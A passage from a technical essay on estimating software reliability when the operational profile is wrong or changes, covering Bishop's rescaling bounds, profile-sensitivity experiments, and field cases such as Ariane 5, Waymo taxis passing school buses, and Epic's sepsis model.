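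Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, propose that evidence of good design practice can support a probability that a program has no faults, because such practice aims to remove them all. If an assessor is 95% sure that the program has none, the chance that it will never fail because of a fault is at least 95%, however long it runs and whatever inputs it receives. The operational profile would then matter much less, but the 95% needs evidence too. Littlewood and Strigini complain that nobody collects figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, proposed experiments to test the link between design evidence and probability.

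Ashmore (2014), of the British defence laboratory Dstl, argues more modestly in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case but probably not in all. He therefore doesn't expect standards to require such measurement, and warns that engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

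### One failure in a billion hours

Both sides agree that testing before release can't show the extremely low failure rates that some systems need. The usual example is aviation, which requires less than one catastrophic failure in 10^9 hours. Littlewood and Strigini explain in their 1993 paper that this requirement isn't excessive, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

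By the formula for a clean record, demonstrating this rate at 95% confidence takes

ln(20) / 10^-9 ≈ 3 × 10^9 failure-free hours

or about 342,000 years for a single copy. A thousand copies running day and night would need 342 years. Bishop notes that engineers often put the practical limit of testing at around 10^-4 to 10^-5 failures per hour, which is at least 10,000 times too high.

Littlewood estimated in 2015 that the critical computers on aircraft such as the A320 had demonstrated a failure rate of about 10^-8 per hour over hundreds of millions of hours of service. But regulators had approved these aircraft before the computers accumulated those hours. Littlewood recalled hearing a regulator say that it might be best not to fly on a new aircraft type until it had a few million failure-free hours.

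Daniels and Tudor treat this limit as a reason to certify software by how its developers built it. Littlewood and Strigini instead think that authorities should either keep such systems out of service or openly accept a less demanding requirement, at least at first, as a political decision about risk.

The limit concerns the amount of evidence, and would remain even if every test came from exactly the right profile. The 5,000 simulated demands at Sizewell B could be a perfect sample of real accidents and still fall far short of supporting a claim of 10^-9. Whether the evidence is representative is a separate question, which more hours don't settle. A hundred copies of the leap-year program, running from 1 March 2016 to 28 February 2020, would accumulate 3.5 million failure-free hours, enough for level 2, without ever running on 29 February.

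Faster computers help with the amount of testing. A thousand machines, each simulating flight at a thousand times its real speed, could complete three billion hours in about four months. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests more feasible, but that doubts about the test equipment and the oracle then become more important. If the simulator left out a condition that occurs in real flight, none of the three billion hours would test the software under that condition.

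## How much a wrong profile changes the estimate

Developers and assessors rarely know the operational profile exactly. Musa thought a profile with errors was far better than none, while Ladkin and Littlewood wanted past and future inputs to have identical distributions. Which advice is more sensible depends on how much an error in the profile changes the estimate. Musa (1994) studied this in *Sensitivity of field failure intensity to operational profile errors*, where field failure intensity is the rate at which customers see failures. Other researchers have tried wrong profiles on simulated programs and on real programs with known faults.

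### Errors in common and rare operations

The formula for the pfd, Σ p_i · q_i, limits the error a wrong profile can cause, provided the failure probability within each class stays the same. If the true share of every class is within 20% of its assumed share, the pfd is within 20% of its estimate, because each term in the sum changes by at most 20%. More generally, the pfd can't rise by more than the largest factor by which any class's share rises.

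The error from a wrong profile can be small. Musa published two profiles for Fone Follower, and the largest increase between the 1999 version and the later one is in answered calls to subscribers without pagers, from 0.18 to 0.21. If a team estimated the failure rate under the 1999 profile and actual use then matched the later one, the failure rate would rise by at most 17%, wherever the faults were. Musa and Williams advise releasing only when the estimate is half the objective, which would easily cover that rise.

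For rare operations, a tiny error in the share can be many times the share itself. If recovery from hardware failure turned out to make up one operation in 10,000 instead of one in a million, the error would be about a hundredth of a percentage point, but the share would be 100 times as high. If recovery always failed, it would then cause 100 failures per million operations, which is as many as the objective allows for the whole service.

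This limit assumes that the software stays the same whichever profile the testers use. If they fix the faults they find, a wrong profile also changes which faults remain. In a hypothetical example, an operation makes up 1% of real use and fails every time. The team runs 500 tests according to its assumed profile and fixes the fault if it appears.

| Share of use the team assumes | Chance that 500 tests miss the fault | Expected failures per million operations in service |
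|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.00004 | 0.4 |
| 1% (correct) | 0.0066 | 66 |
| 0.5% | 0.082 | 820 |
| 0.2% | 0.37 | 3,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.61 | 6,100 |

Assuming half the true share makes the expected failure rate 12 times as high, and assuming a tenth makes it 92 times as high. Overestimating the share only uses up some tests that the team could have run elsewhere.

### What the reliability-growth models predicted

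The experiments of the 1990s tested reliability-growth models, which fit a curve to the failures seen during testing and extend it into the future. Musa and Ackerman's two models are examples.

Chen, Mathur and Rego, in *A Case Study to Investigate Sensitivity of Reliability Estimates to Errors in Operational Profile*, used a simulator that generates random flow graphs (networks of steps and branches that stand in for programs). They introduced errors into the profile and calculated reliability with two standard models and with versions of those two that account for how much of the code the tests have run. With all four models, the error in the reliability estimate grew nonlinearly with the error in the profile. Chen, Garg and colleagues report the same result for the two standard models in *Investigating Coverage-Reliability Relationship and Sensitivity of Reliability Estimates to Errors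 in the Operational Profile*.

For a program that doesn't change, the pfd is a linear function of the shares, so any curve must have another cause. Removing faults during testing is a likely one, since it produces a sharp curve in the example above.

Pasquini, Crespo and Matrella (1996), in *Sensitivity of reliability-growth models to operational profile errors vs testing accuracy*, found more reassuringly that errors in the profile did not heavily affect the accuracy of reliability-growth models' predictions. They applied several models while testing a real system with known faults, so they could compare each model's estimate with the system's actual reliability, and they repeated the comparison for various profiles. The effect of profile errors depended on how accurately the system had been tested.

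A later experiment found that such models can be inaccurate even with the right profile. Chen, Lyu and Wong (2001), in *Effect of Code Coverage on Software Reliability Measurement*, tested a program of about 10,000 lines, written for the European Space Agency, that lets users describe an array of antennas. It contained 33 faults that its programmers had made by accident. They used the same operational profile for testing and for measuring reliability, but one standard model still overestimated reliability by 3.1% to 12.4%, and the other by 2.1% to 7.9%. On a simulated program with 1,000 steps, the first model's estimate was 34% too high at one point.

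They attribute this to tests that repeat what earlier tests have done. As testing goes on, fewer tests reach new code and the intervals between failures lengthen, so the model estimates higher reliability. When they discounted the time spent on tests that neither reached new code nor caused a failure, the overestimates for the antenna program fell to about 2% or less.

Chen and colleagues remark that growth models' estimates are somewhat insensitive to changes in the profile, while actual reliability is sensitive to them. A growth model uses only the times of failures during testing, so its estimate does not change if customers then use the software differently. A stable estimate is therefore no evidence that the software's reliability is stable.

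### A reactor program tested on the wrong inputs

Bishop quantified the effect when he tried his rescaling method on two programs. One, from an earlier experiment called PODS, calculates a reactor's power from several sensor readings and decides whether to shut the reactor down. He ran it for 10,000 cycles on each of three kinds of random input and counted how often each segment of code ran. Even inputs made all sensor values equally likely, central inputs made middle values the most likely, and extreme inputs favoured both ends of the range.

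He used these counts to calculate how much the upper bound on the failure probability would rise if testers used one kind of input and the reactor then supplied another. The last column gives his upper limit for any future profile.

| Kind of input in testing | Factor for use on even inputs | Factor for use on extreme inputs | Factor for use on central inputs | Limit for any use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
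| Even | 1.00 | 1.21 | 0.90 | 6.6 |
| Extreme | 3.20 | 1.00 | 6.17 | 10.0 |
| Central | 114.86 | 345.97 | 1.00 | 1,059 |

With 12 initial faults and 10,000 tests, the bound is about 0.00044 before any change in profile. After testing on central inputs, it rises to about 0.05 for use on evenly spread inputs and 0.15 for use on extreme ones. After testing on evenly spread inputs, no bound in the table exceeds 0.0006.

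The reason is that much of the program's logic checks whether readings are near their limits, and central inputs seldom reach those checks. Six of the 140 segments that could run never did, so Bishop gave each a substitute rate of 1/(e·T) runs per test, where T is the number of tests. For 10,000 tests that is 0.000037, but he prints 0.00037. If he used the printed figure, the factors of 115 and 346 are too low.

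Wohlin argues that a wrong profile will usually make software look more reliable than it is, because testing is thorough where people expect heavy use, so unexpected use reaches less tested parts. The bottom row of the table fits this argument. Testers could also easily choose the wrong profile for a reactor-trip program, since its sensors show middling values nearly all the time and its job is to respond to the exceptions. The Sizewell B testers avoided this by drawing their demands from simulated accidents instead of normal operation.

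But the table also shows a change of use that lowers the bound. If testers spread their inputs evenly and users then supply mostly central ones, the bound is multiplied by 0.90, because central inputs follow shorter paths, which on average contain fewer faults.

### Calculated factors and measured failure rates

The factors in the table come only from counts of how often code ran, so they don't mean that failures became 115 or 346 times as frequent. Bishop measured failures separately by switching on the 12 known faults one at a time and running the program long enough to see how often each caused a failure under each kind of input. He then used these rates to calculate how the failure probability would fall as testing removed the faults, and how it would change if the inputs changed after a given number of tests.

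When he moved from central to even inputs, the failure probability rose by several orders of magnitude but stayed below the rescaled bound. When he moved from even to central inputs, it fell by more than the factor of 0.90 would suggest.

His other program also processes descriptions of antenna arrays for the European Space Agency, and it had 28 known faults. He generated random descriptions under two profiles, P1 and P2, in which features of the antennas occurred at different rates. The calculated factor was 1.1 when the program was tested under P1 and used under P2, and 3.8 when the order was reversed. In the first case the failure probability fell, although the bound rose slightly. In the second case the failure probability was consistent with the higher bound. He couldn't calculate a limit for every possible profile, because the program's routines can call themselves any number of times.

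In *Estimating PLC logic program reliability*, Bishop later examined a programmable logic controller (an industrial computer) that moves a mechanical device and prevents unsafe movements. It has 36 on/off inputs and ten outputs. The customer's tests of an early version had found six faults. Bishop switched these back on one at a time and measured their failure rates under two profiles. In the uniform profile, each input is on half the time. In the other, called the balanced profile here, he adjusted the inputs so that each output would be on a reasonable share of the time.

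| Fault | Failures per test, uniform inputs | Failures per test, balanced inputs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00020 | 0.008 | 40 |
| 2 | 0.00014 | 0.40 | 2,900 |
| 3 | 0.00015 | 0.40 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 0.00004 | 0.39 | 9,800 |
| 5 | 0.00021 | 0.39 | 1,900 |
| 6 | 0.00002 | 0.30 | 15,000 |

These measurements can be used to check the calculated factors. Suppose testers run 10,000 uniform tests, correcting each fault when it appears, and the controller then receives balanced inputs. Bishop's formula gives an expected failure probability of about 0.00016 at the end of testing and 0.74 after the change, roughly 4,500 times as high.

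Bishop's average scale factor for this change was 1,893, which would give a bound of only about 0.42. His more pessimistic factor of 3,775, which assumes that the six faults are in the six worst places, gives 0.83. Only the pessimistic factor gave a safe bound. Bishop thinks the faults may disproportionately affect the outputs that uniform testing exercised least. He had already acknowledged that averaging over the whole program has this weakness.

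The opposite change, from balanced to uniform inputs, does no harm. Faults 2 to 6 have almost certainly appeared within 100 balanced tests. Fault 1 may remain, but it causes only a fortieth as many failures under uniform inputs as under balanced ones.

The two studies also had opposite results for uniform inputs, which were the safest of the three choices for the reactor program and a very poor choice for the controller. When the 36 switches are set at random, most of the combinations make no sense and few turn an output on. If an output needs ten switches on at once, for example, a random setting will produce it about once in 1,000 tests. So choosing all inputs equally often doesn't reliably protect testers who don't know the profile, because how well it works depends on which inputs lead to which parts of the program.

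### Why the studies seem to disagree

A 10% error in the probability of a well-tested class changes the estimate by at most about 10% of that class's contribution. Bishop's largest factors came from parts of a program going from almost no use to regular use. The study by Pasquini and colleagues does not contradict the central-input case, because the two concern different kinds of error in different programs.

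Part of the difference may also come from the scale on which researchers report errors. Suppose a profile shift raises the pfd from 0.0001 to 0.0115, a factor of 115. The reliability of a single run falls from 0.9999 to 0.9885, a drop of a little over 1% that would hardly show on a chart. But a customer who uses the software 1,000 times would see about 11 failures instead of probably none. The growth models' errors also look small when reported as reliability. A 3.1% overestimate of a true reliability of 0.96 gives 0.99, so the estimated failure probability is 0.01 when it should be 0.04.

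The effect of a change in profile also depends on how much testing came before it. Testing removes the faults that common inputs expose, so those that survive tend to be in code the tests seldom reach. In the controller, after 100 uniform tests nearly all six faults would remain, and the failure probability under the testing profile would be about 0.00075. After 100,000 tests it would be about 0.0000034, and the faults most likely to remain would be 4 and 6, which have the highest ratios in the table. The software would be better under both profiles, but changing to balanced inputs would multiply its failure probability by nearly 14,000, up from about 2,500 after 100 tests, so its test record would be a worse guide to its failure rate under balanced inputs.

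Kamavaram and Goševa-Popstojanova (2003), in *Sensitivity of Software Usage to Changes in the Operational Profile*, make a related argument without failure data. They model use as a Markov chain of software components and calculate upper limits on how much each component's share of activity can change. In an online shop, they compare occasional buyers with heavy buyers. The limit on relative change is by far the largest for the "Pay" component, about a thousand times the limit for browsing. By their figures, an occasional buyer pays in about one visit in 23. They share Leveson's concern about error-handling code that rarely runs.

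The argument is weaker when they apply it to the European Space Agency's antenna software, which they divide into three components. The formatter runs least often and has the highest limit, 81%, compared with 59% for the component that does the computing. But if one calculates the second profile directly from their transition probabilities, the formatter's share falls by 8% and the computing component's by 19%. So a rarely used component can change a great deal in proportion to its use, but it doesn't always change the most.

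### Testing when the profile is partly known

Adding tests for the code that runs least, as Bishop advises, can be overdone. For the reactor program, a mild bias towards extreme values reduced the limit for any future profile from 6.6 to 5.0, but a strong bias raised it to 10. He suggests the buyer could calculate this limit before accepting a product, so that everyone knows how much the claim relies on the expected profile.

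For the controller, balanced testing found all six faults within 486 tests. Uniform testing found only one after 3,000 tests and four after 10,000. The customer's set of 10,000 tests, which combined realistic operating sequences with other kinds, found all six. Only 159 of these tests were operating sequences, but Bishop found them the most effective at exercising the logic. Realistic use and deliberate coverage of rare conditions were both better than uniformly random inputs, though the balanced tests would have been useless for predicting the failure rate in normal operation.

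Haensel, Adriano and colleagues (2020), in *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing*, deal with a profile that developers learn while the product is in use. Automated vehicles begin in one city and later move to others. The vehicles report their planned path, position, speed and orientation, and the manufacturer sorts these reports into classes and counts them. If class i has a share p_i of use and has had t_i tests without failure, the estimated pfd is

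Σ p_i / (2 + t_i)

The manufacturer recalculates this as the counts change and weights it by the frequency and severity of hazards such as a burst tyre. It can then run enough extra tests to keep the risk below a limit, run a fixed number of tests where they reduce the risk most, or combine the two. Haensel and colleagues tried this with data from two real cities with distinct traffic patterns, and report that they could measure and control the risk under various changes.

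Their formula is less sensitive to a shift in the profile than a worst-case bound. In Bishop and Povyakalo's five-class example, a tenth of demand moves to a class with only six tests. The formula's estimate rises about ninefold, from 0.0016 to 0.014, while the exact 95% bound rises fortyfold. Running 300 more tests on that class brings the estimate back to 0.0016, which agrees with Bishop and Povyakalo's rule for extra tests.

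But the starting estimate depends on how finely the engineers divide use. If they treated all 3,000 tests as a single class, the same evidence would give 0.00033, a fifth as much. The formula also assumes that the chance of a hazard doesn't depend on how the vehicle is driving, which is doubtful for burst tyres, since speed and load affect the chance of a burst.

Pooling the data can at first hide how much driving in a new city differs from driving in the old one. The method adds new counts to the old ones, so if a manufacturer has a million observations from the first city and 10,000 from the second, the second city has about 1% of the weight. Suppose a class of situation makes up 0.2% of driving in the first city and 10.2% in the second. Its pooled share would be 0.3%. That is correct for the fleet's driving so far, but it is too low by a factor of 34 for someone who lives in the second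 city. A manufacturer that wanted to protect people there would have to calculate their risk from that city's counts.

### Limits of small programs with known faults

These experiments included only faults that somebody had already found. They left out any fault too rare for testers or users to have met. Those are the faults that a change of profile is most likely to expose, so the measured increases in failure probability could be too low. For the reactor and antenna programs, Bishop also measured each fault alone and added the rates together, assuming that no two faults cause a failure on the same test. This method can't reveal faults that cause failures only in combination, or those that hide each other.

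There are also fewer independent programs than the number of papers suggests. Pasquini supplied the antenna program for the 2001 study by Chen and colleagues. Bishop's second program and Kamavaram and Goševa-Popstojanova's first example are evidently the same program or closely related to it. The reactor program has fixed loops and few enough segments that Bishop could work out the maximum rate at which each could run. He couldn't do that even for the antenna program, and it would be much harder for an operating system. He says his theory needs trials on a range of other software.

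The researchers also chose both profiles in each experiment, knew when the inputs changed, and could record every demand before and after. The input ranges, the program version and the machine stayed the same. The experiments are therefore a fair test of how a change in the mix of inputs affects an estimate, but they include nothing like Ladkin's GPS jammer or the new chips in his temperature sensor.

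## What happened when conditions changed in service

Researchers controlled how and when the inputs changed in the experiments with wrong profiles, whereas changes in service are unplanned, and a failure is often the first sign of them. Records from deployed systems are therefore messier, but they show how far real use can depart from what developers expected. They also show whether comparing the old and new conditions in advance would have revealed the difference.

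### What users do that tests don't

Developers put their first assumptions about use into their tests. In *Behavioral Execution Comparison*, Wang, Brun and Orso (2017) measured how closely such tests resemble real use in four Java programs. For JetUML, an editor for software diagrams, they recorded 83 students on an online master's course, most of them professional developers, drawing diagrams for their course projects. The other three, Commons IO, Commons Lang and Log4j, are libraries, which are collections of code that other programs call, so for each library they ran the tests of five open-source projects that depended on it.

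They then calculated what share of the behaviour in the field had never occurred in the developers' tests. They described behaviour in four ways: the statements that ran, the methods (named blocks of code) that ran, the small artificial faults that an execution exposed, and the short sequences of methods that ran one after another.

| Program | Statements missing from the tests | Methods missing | Artificial faults missed | Sequences missing |
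|---|---|---|---|---|
| JetUML | 13.0% | 15.4% | not measured | 80.5% |
| Commons IO | 0.5% | 2.2% | 18.2% | 35.4% |
| Commons Lang | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 24.3% |
| Log4j | 10.8% | 12.2% | 6.5% | 70.4% |
| Average | 6.2% | 7.7% | 8.6% | 52.6% |

The tests for Commons Lang ran almost every statement that the client projects ran, but missed a quarter of the sequences. In JetUML, most of the behaviour the tests missed was users doing familiar things in a different order. Every test pasted immediately after copying, but some users copied, then cut, then pasted. Some users chose "Undo" as their first action after starting the program, which crashed it. JetUML's developers accepted this as a defect and fixed it.

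A Markov chain of JetUML sessions would have revealed the crash, because the probability of starting a session with "Undo" would have been zero in the tests and above zero in use. Comparing only how often tests and users chose each command would have missed it, just as a list of frequencies could not separate the office and home subscribers of the call-forwarding service.

Adding automatically generated tests didn't help much. Coverage of JetUML's code rose from 79.9% to 87.2%, but the larger test set still missed 76.7% of the users' sequences and didn't find the crash.

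The 80.5% for JetUML counts distinct sequences, so one that a single student produced once counts as much as one that every student produced many times. A reliability claim is limited by the share of actual use that was unlike the tests, which could be much smaller. The study shows how far tests can differ from use when developers rely on their own idea of what users will do. It doesn't show that Musa's method fails, because the developers hadn't written their tests as a sample of use. Wang's later thesis, *Improving in-house testing using field execution data*, uses field records to improve the tests.

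The evidence for the libraries is weaker than for JetUML, because it uses one set of developers' tests as a substitute for use in service. But JetUML's users were all students doing the same kind of task, and a more varied group would probably have done more things the developers hadn't expected.

### A telephone switch after its trials

The failure record of the Tropico-R, a Brazilian telephone switch, runs from testing into service. Bishop plotted the average time between failures for one version against its accumulated hours of use. The average rose at first, then dropped suddenly after about 0.1 years. He thinks this might mark the move from field trials to full operation, when the operational profile could have changed dramatically.

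Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, had already studied the same switch, using data from *Software reliability analysis of three successive generations of a Switching System* (Kaâniche, Kanoun and colleagues, 1994). They say the switch went through nine months of validation testing before it entered operation. They think the long intervals between failures at the start probably came from this testing, which may not have matched real use. They link short intervals later in the record to new installations. Each site had its own pattern of use and possibly its own software options, so each could reach parts of the program that no earlier site had used.

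Their theory shows why such drops should happen repeatedly. It is also the source of the bound that Bishop later rescaled for new profiles. Under this bound, the average time between failures after a period of use t is at least e · t/F, where F is the number of faults at the start. Bishop and Bloomfield put F at 175 for this switch, 1.5 times the number of known faults. The average time between failures is then at least about 14 hours after 0.1 years of use, and 57 days after ten years.

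If a program has several modes of use and customers enter them one after another, the faults in each new mode have had no chance to appear. For someone using that mode, operating time therefore counts from zero again. The guaranteed time between failures drops at each new mode and then climbs, producing a sawtooth graph. Once customers have used every mode, the original formula holds again, so the long-run bound still holds despite changes of use. However, engineers at the newest site will still meet the faults that nobody else's calls have triggered.

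None of this proves that a profile shift caused the drop. The published record gives failure times but doesn't describe the calls the switch was handling, and Bishop's explanation is a suggestion. *Software reliability evaluation of the TROPICO-R switching system* covers 461 failure reports from 27 months of validation, trials and operation. It found that reliability-growth models had difficulty reproducing the data when the trend changed in ways they didn't assume, so it used a statistical trend test to divide the record into stretches that a model could fit. That test detects a change only after failures have begun to arrive at a new rate.

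The manufacturer knew when the trials would end, where the next switches were going and which options each site had ordered, so it could have earlier compared the traffic expected at each site with the traffic in the trials. This would have predicted the drop only if traffic was the cause.

For a new release of an established product, developers already have a record from real customers. *Estimating the failure rate of evolving software systems* (2000), a Bell Labs paper, notes that load tests may not represent customers' usage patterns and that projects have little time for them. It proposes estimating the failure rate from the previous release's field record and a description of how the new release differs, then updating that estimate with load test results. The initial estimate reflects existing customers' usage, so the method suits a new version for existing sites, but that record would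 not cover a site with different traffic either.

### Ariane 5 and a number that had always been small

In the dispute between Leveson and Ladkin, Ariane 5 was an example of how two sets of inputs could look almost identical or completely different. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) gives the details that determine what a comparison would have found.

Ariane 5 flew for the first time on 4 June 1996 and broke up about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. It measured its position and movement with an inertial reference system, which contained gyroscopes, accelerometers and a computer. The system's design, and especially its software, was practically the same as on Ariane 4.

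Part of that software aligns the instruments while the rocket stands on the launch pad. It serves no purpose after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. On earlier Ariane models, this feature let the launch team restart a countdown halted in its last few seconds without repeating the full alignment, which takes 45 minutes or more. The team had used it once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software. The board presumes that engineers thought it unwise to change something that worked well.

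The alignment software converted a number related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit format into a 16-bit one, which can't hold a value above 32,767. Ariane 5 builds up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. About 30 seconds after lift-off, and ten seconds before the alignment software would have switched itself off, the number became too large to convert. The computer running the software shut itself down, as its specification required after any such error. The back-up unit had the same hardware and software and had stopped a fraction of a second earlier for the same reason. The main computer then treated diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't occurred.

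The developers had foreseen this kind of error and identified seven variables that could cause one. They protected four and left three unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80%, reasoning that those three were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. This was true of horizontal velocity on Ariane 4, because the rocket's path in its first 40 seconds could not produce a value near the limit. But the board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check. Later engineers could not tell from the code or the unit's specification that the decision's safety depended on Ariane 4's flight path.

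More flights of Ariane 4 could not have exposed the fault or given more information about Ariane 5, because the conversion was certain to succeed on each of them.

Engineers had the trajectory figures for both rockets, and comparing them would have revealed the difference. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements. In 1992 they had also decided to use software models instead of the real units in the full flight simulations, partly because they considered the units already qualified. The board says that feeding the unit simulated acceleration signals for the predicted flight would have exposed the problem on the ground. After the accident, simulations with the real trajectory reproduced the failure.

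Assessors still had to judge what to compare. An assessor who compared functions would have accepted the reuse, because the same unit was doing the same job in the same family of rockets. The board recommended a much more specific review, in which engineers identify every assumption the code makes about the values it receives and check each against the limits on the equipment's use. Such a review requires detailed knowledge of the program, which Graydon doubted most engineers have.

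### Driverless cars in new cities

A driverless taxi service changes its environment whenever it opens in another city. A vehicle's operational design domain is the range of conditions in which it is meant to work, such as roads, weather and speeds. Two cities can both fall within that range and still differ in how often each condition occurs.

Companies usually present the safety of their driverless cars as a comparison with human drivers, and the result depends on where each group drives. In a hypothetical city, people crash twice per million miles in the suburbs and six times downtown. They drive 20% of their miles downtown, so they average 2.8 crashes per million miles. A driverless fleet that drives 60% of its miles downtown has 3.5 crashes per million miles. That is more than the human average, but fewer than the 4.4 that people would have if they divided their miles as the fleet does.

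*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on insurance, describes several studies of Waymo's driverless taxis. One covered 7.1 million miles and adjusted the figures for human drivers to account for vehicle type, road type and unreported crashes. It found that the taxis had 55% fewer police-reported crashes and 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury than human drivers. Another covered 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. It used insurance claims and adjusted the human figures to the zip codes where the taxis drove. Claims for property damage were 88% lower and claims for injury 92% lower than for drivers in general, and 86% and 90% lower than for people in recent cars with modern driver-assistance systems.

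*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises a larger comparison over 56.7 million miles, which separated crashes into eleven types. The biggest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. When the cars move to a new city, an assessor can use a breakdown like this to ask whether the city has more of the situations in which they do less well.

The result also depends on which human drivers are used for comparison. Cruise, a former competitor of Waymo, compared its first million driverless miles with 5.6 million miles of human ride-hail driving in San Francisco. The study behind the human figure estimated one crash per 15,414 miles, or about 65 per million. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) criticises assumptions in that work that made human ride-hail drivers appear to crash more often than they do, which would make any fleet compared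 with them look safer.

All these corrections adjust the human side of the comparison to match the streets the fleet has already driven, which helps show whether the cars have been safer than people there. Applying the fleet's record to other streets would instead require adjusting that record to match the mix of driving there. By the end of 2025, Waymo had reported 170.7 million miles with no human driver across four metropolitan areas. Much of that experience should carry over, because traffic lights, pedestrians and parked cars are similar in most American cities. But almost none of those miles include conditions that a new city has and the old ones lacked.

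After Waymo began carrying passengers in Austin and Atlanta in 2025, its most prominent difficulty was with school buses. When a bus stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and extends a stop sign, and other drivers must wait. That autumn, Waymo's cars drove past buses that were doing this. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported at least two dozen violations in Austin by January 2026, none of which involved a collision.

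The oracle in the crash comparisons recorded only crashes and insurance claims, so every one of these incidents would have counted as a success. An assessor could have weighted the crash record perfectly and still learned nothing about the buses.

Waymo finished a software update on 17 November 2025. In a letter dated 20 November, the Austin school district said that five incidents had occurred that month after the company's updates, as Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026) reports. Waymo formally recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December. It also met the district that month to review how to collect data on the buses' light patterns under various conditions, according to Lung and Carlson (2026), in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*

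The meeting suggests that Waymo's data on Austin's buses was incomplete, though there is no public finding that this caused the failures. A fleet operator can collect such data before it opens in a city, because the school district knows its buses, their lights and their timetable. This check would have taken little effort and covered the situations where a mistake could kill a child.

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus in Austin that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car's system asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past. Six vehicles passed the same bus, as Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports from the federal investigators' preliminary findings. The software had checked with a person,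 who gave the wrong answer, so a record of the software alone would not have shown the cause.

Waymo says that its cars handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week and do better than people. Its safety chief pointed out that human drivers in Austin used to commit more than 10,000 violations a year. These figures are not enough to compare the two, because the 10,000 violations come from far more drivers and the thousands of weekly encounters are a national figure. Comparing rates would require knowing how often each group met a stopped bus in Austin.

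In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, began a formal review of the recall covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a news site's account of the agency's filing, reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified in its earlier investigation happened after the update. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

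Most of the incidents came after the update, but so did about six of the nine months of the school year, so the majority doesn't mean that the update made things worse. If NHTSA's count covered the whole year and the fleet drove the same amount each month, about two-thirds of the incidents would have come after the update if it had changed nothing, and about one in six if it had removed nine in ten failures. On those assumptions, the update removed far fewer than nine in ten failures. The review has not yet reached a conclusion, and the earlier count may also reflect closer attention to the cars once the problem was known.

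Conditions can also change in a city where the cars have a long record. In December 2025 a major power failure in San Francisco turned off traffic lights, and Waymo's cars froze and blocked other traffic. Comparing the city with itself a month earlier would not have revealed this risk. Someone had to think of a power cut as a condition and check how many of the past miles included one.

### A sepsis alert at another hospital

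Software can also start serving people who differ from those it served before. An early and well-known case is a model by Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software runs in hundreds of American hospitals. The model estimates which patients are developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that needs quick treatment. Hospitals could switch it on in software they already had.

Epic had reported that the model separated patients with and without sepsis fairly well, with an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. This score is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis above a randomly chosen patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a check on about 38,000 stays in their own hospital and found a score of 0.63. At a typical alert setting, the model missed two-thirds of the patients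 who developed sepsis. It still raised an alert in 18% of all stays, and only about one alert in eight was correct.

A different mix of patients can explain part of the drop in performance, even if the model treats each kind of patient the same way. If sepsis were half as common in another hospital, and the model caught the same share of cases and raised false alarms at the same rate, only about one alert in 16 would be correct. But the area under the curve does not depend on how common sepsis is, so its fall to 0.63 must have another cause, such as sicker patients who are harder to tell apart or doctors who order tests at different times. Reweighting Epic's old results by the number of sepsis cases would therefore not have predicted that fall.

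The two figures were also based on different definitions of when a patient had sepsis, so different outcomes counted as failures. Zhao's point about users with different requirements applies here. A hospital that wants an early warning will see little value in an alert that arrives after its doctors have begun treatment, even if the developer counts that alert as correct.

In 2022 Epic revised the model and began advising hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. A hospital that does this can rely on evidence from its own patients instead of assuming that other hospitals' experience carries over. Local training only works if the hospital has enough past cases, and the trained model can become outdated as the hospital's patients and treatments change.

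The Michigan hospital already had the records it needed to measure the model's loss of performance. It could run the model on past stays, without showing any alerts to doctors, and count how many cases of sepsis the model would have caught. Comparing patients' ages and diagnoses with those in Epic's data might have raised doubts, but it would not have measured the loss.

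## How to show that past and future use are alike

Unlike the Michigan hospital, many buyers don't know what the correct outputs would have been, or can't yet run the software on their own equipment. They have to compare a description of past use with a description of the planned use, and argue that the software's record applies to the planned use because the two uses are alike.

Littlewood and Strigini say there is no definitive way to measure how accurate a profile is, even after operating experience has revealed the true one. They still advise comparing the two, because a large difference is a warning that the reliability figures may be wrong.

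### What to compare

Their manual tells testers to consider not only the obvious input variables but also the order and timing of inputs, the program's internal state, and conditions on the computer such as its load and how full its disk is. Most of the failures in earlier sections involved at least one of these additional factors.

| What to compare | What an assessor would record | Case where it mattered |
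|---|---|---|
| Input values and their frequencies | Range and distribution of each variable | Horizontal velocity on Ariane 5 |
| Combinations of values | How often values occur together | The 36 switches of Bishop's controller |
| Sequence | Order of operations since start-up | "Undo" as the first action in JetUML |
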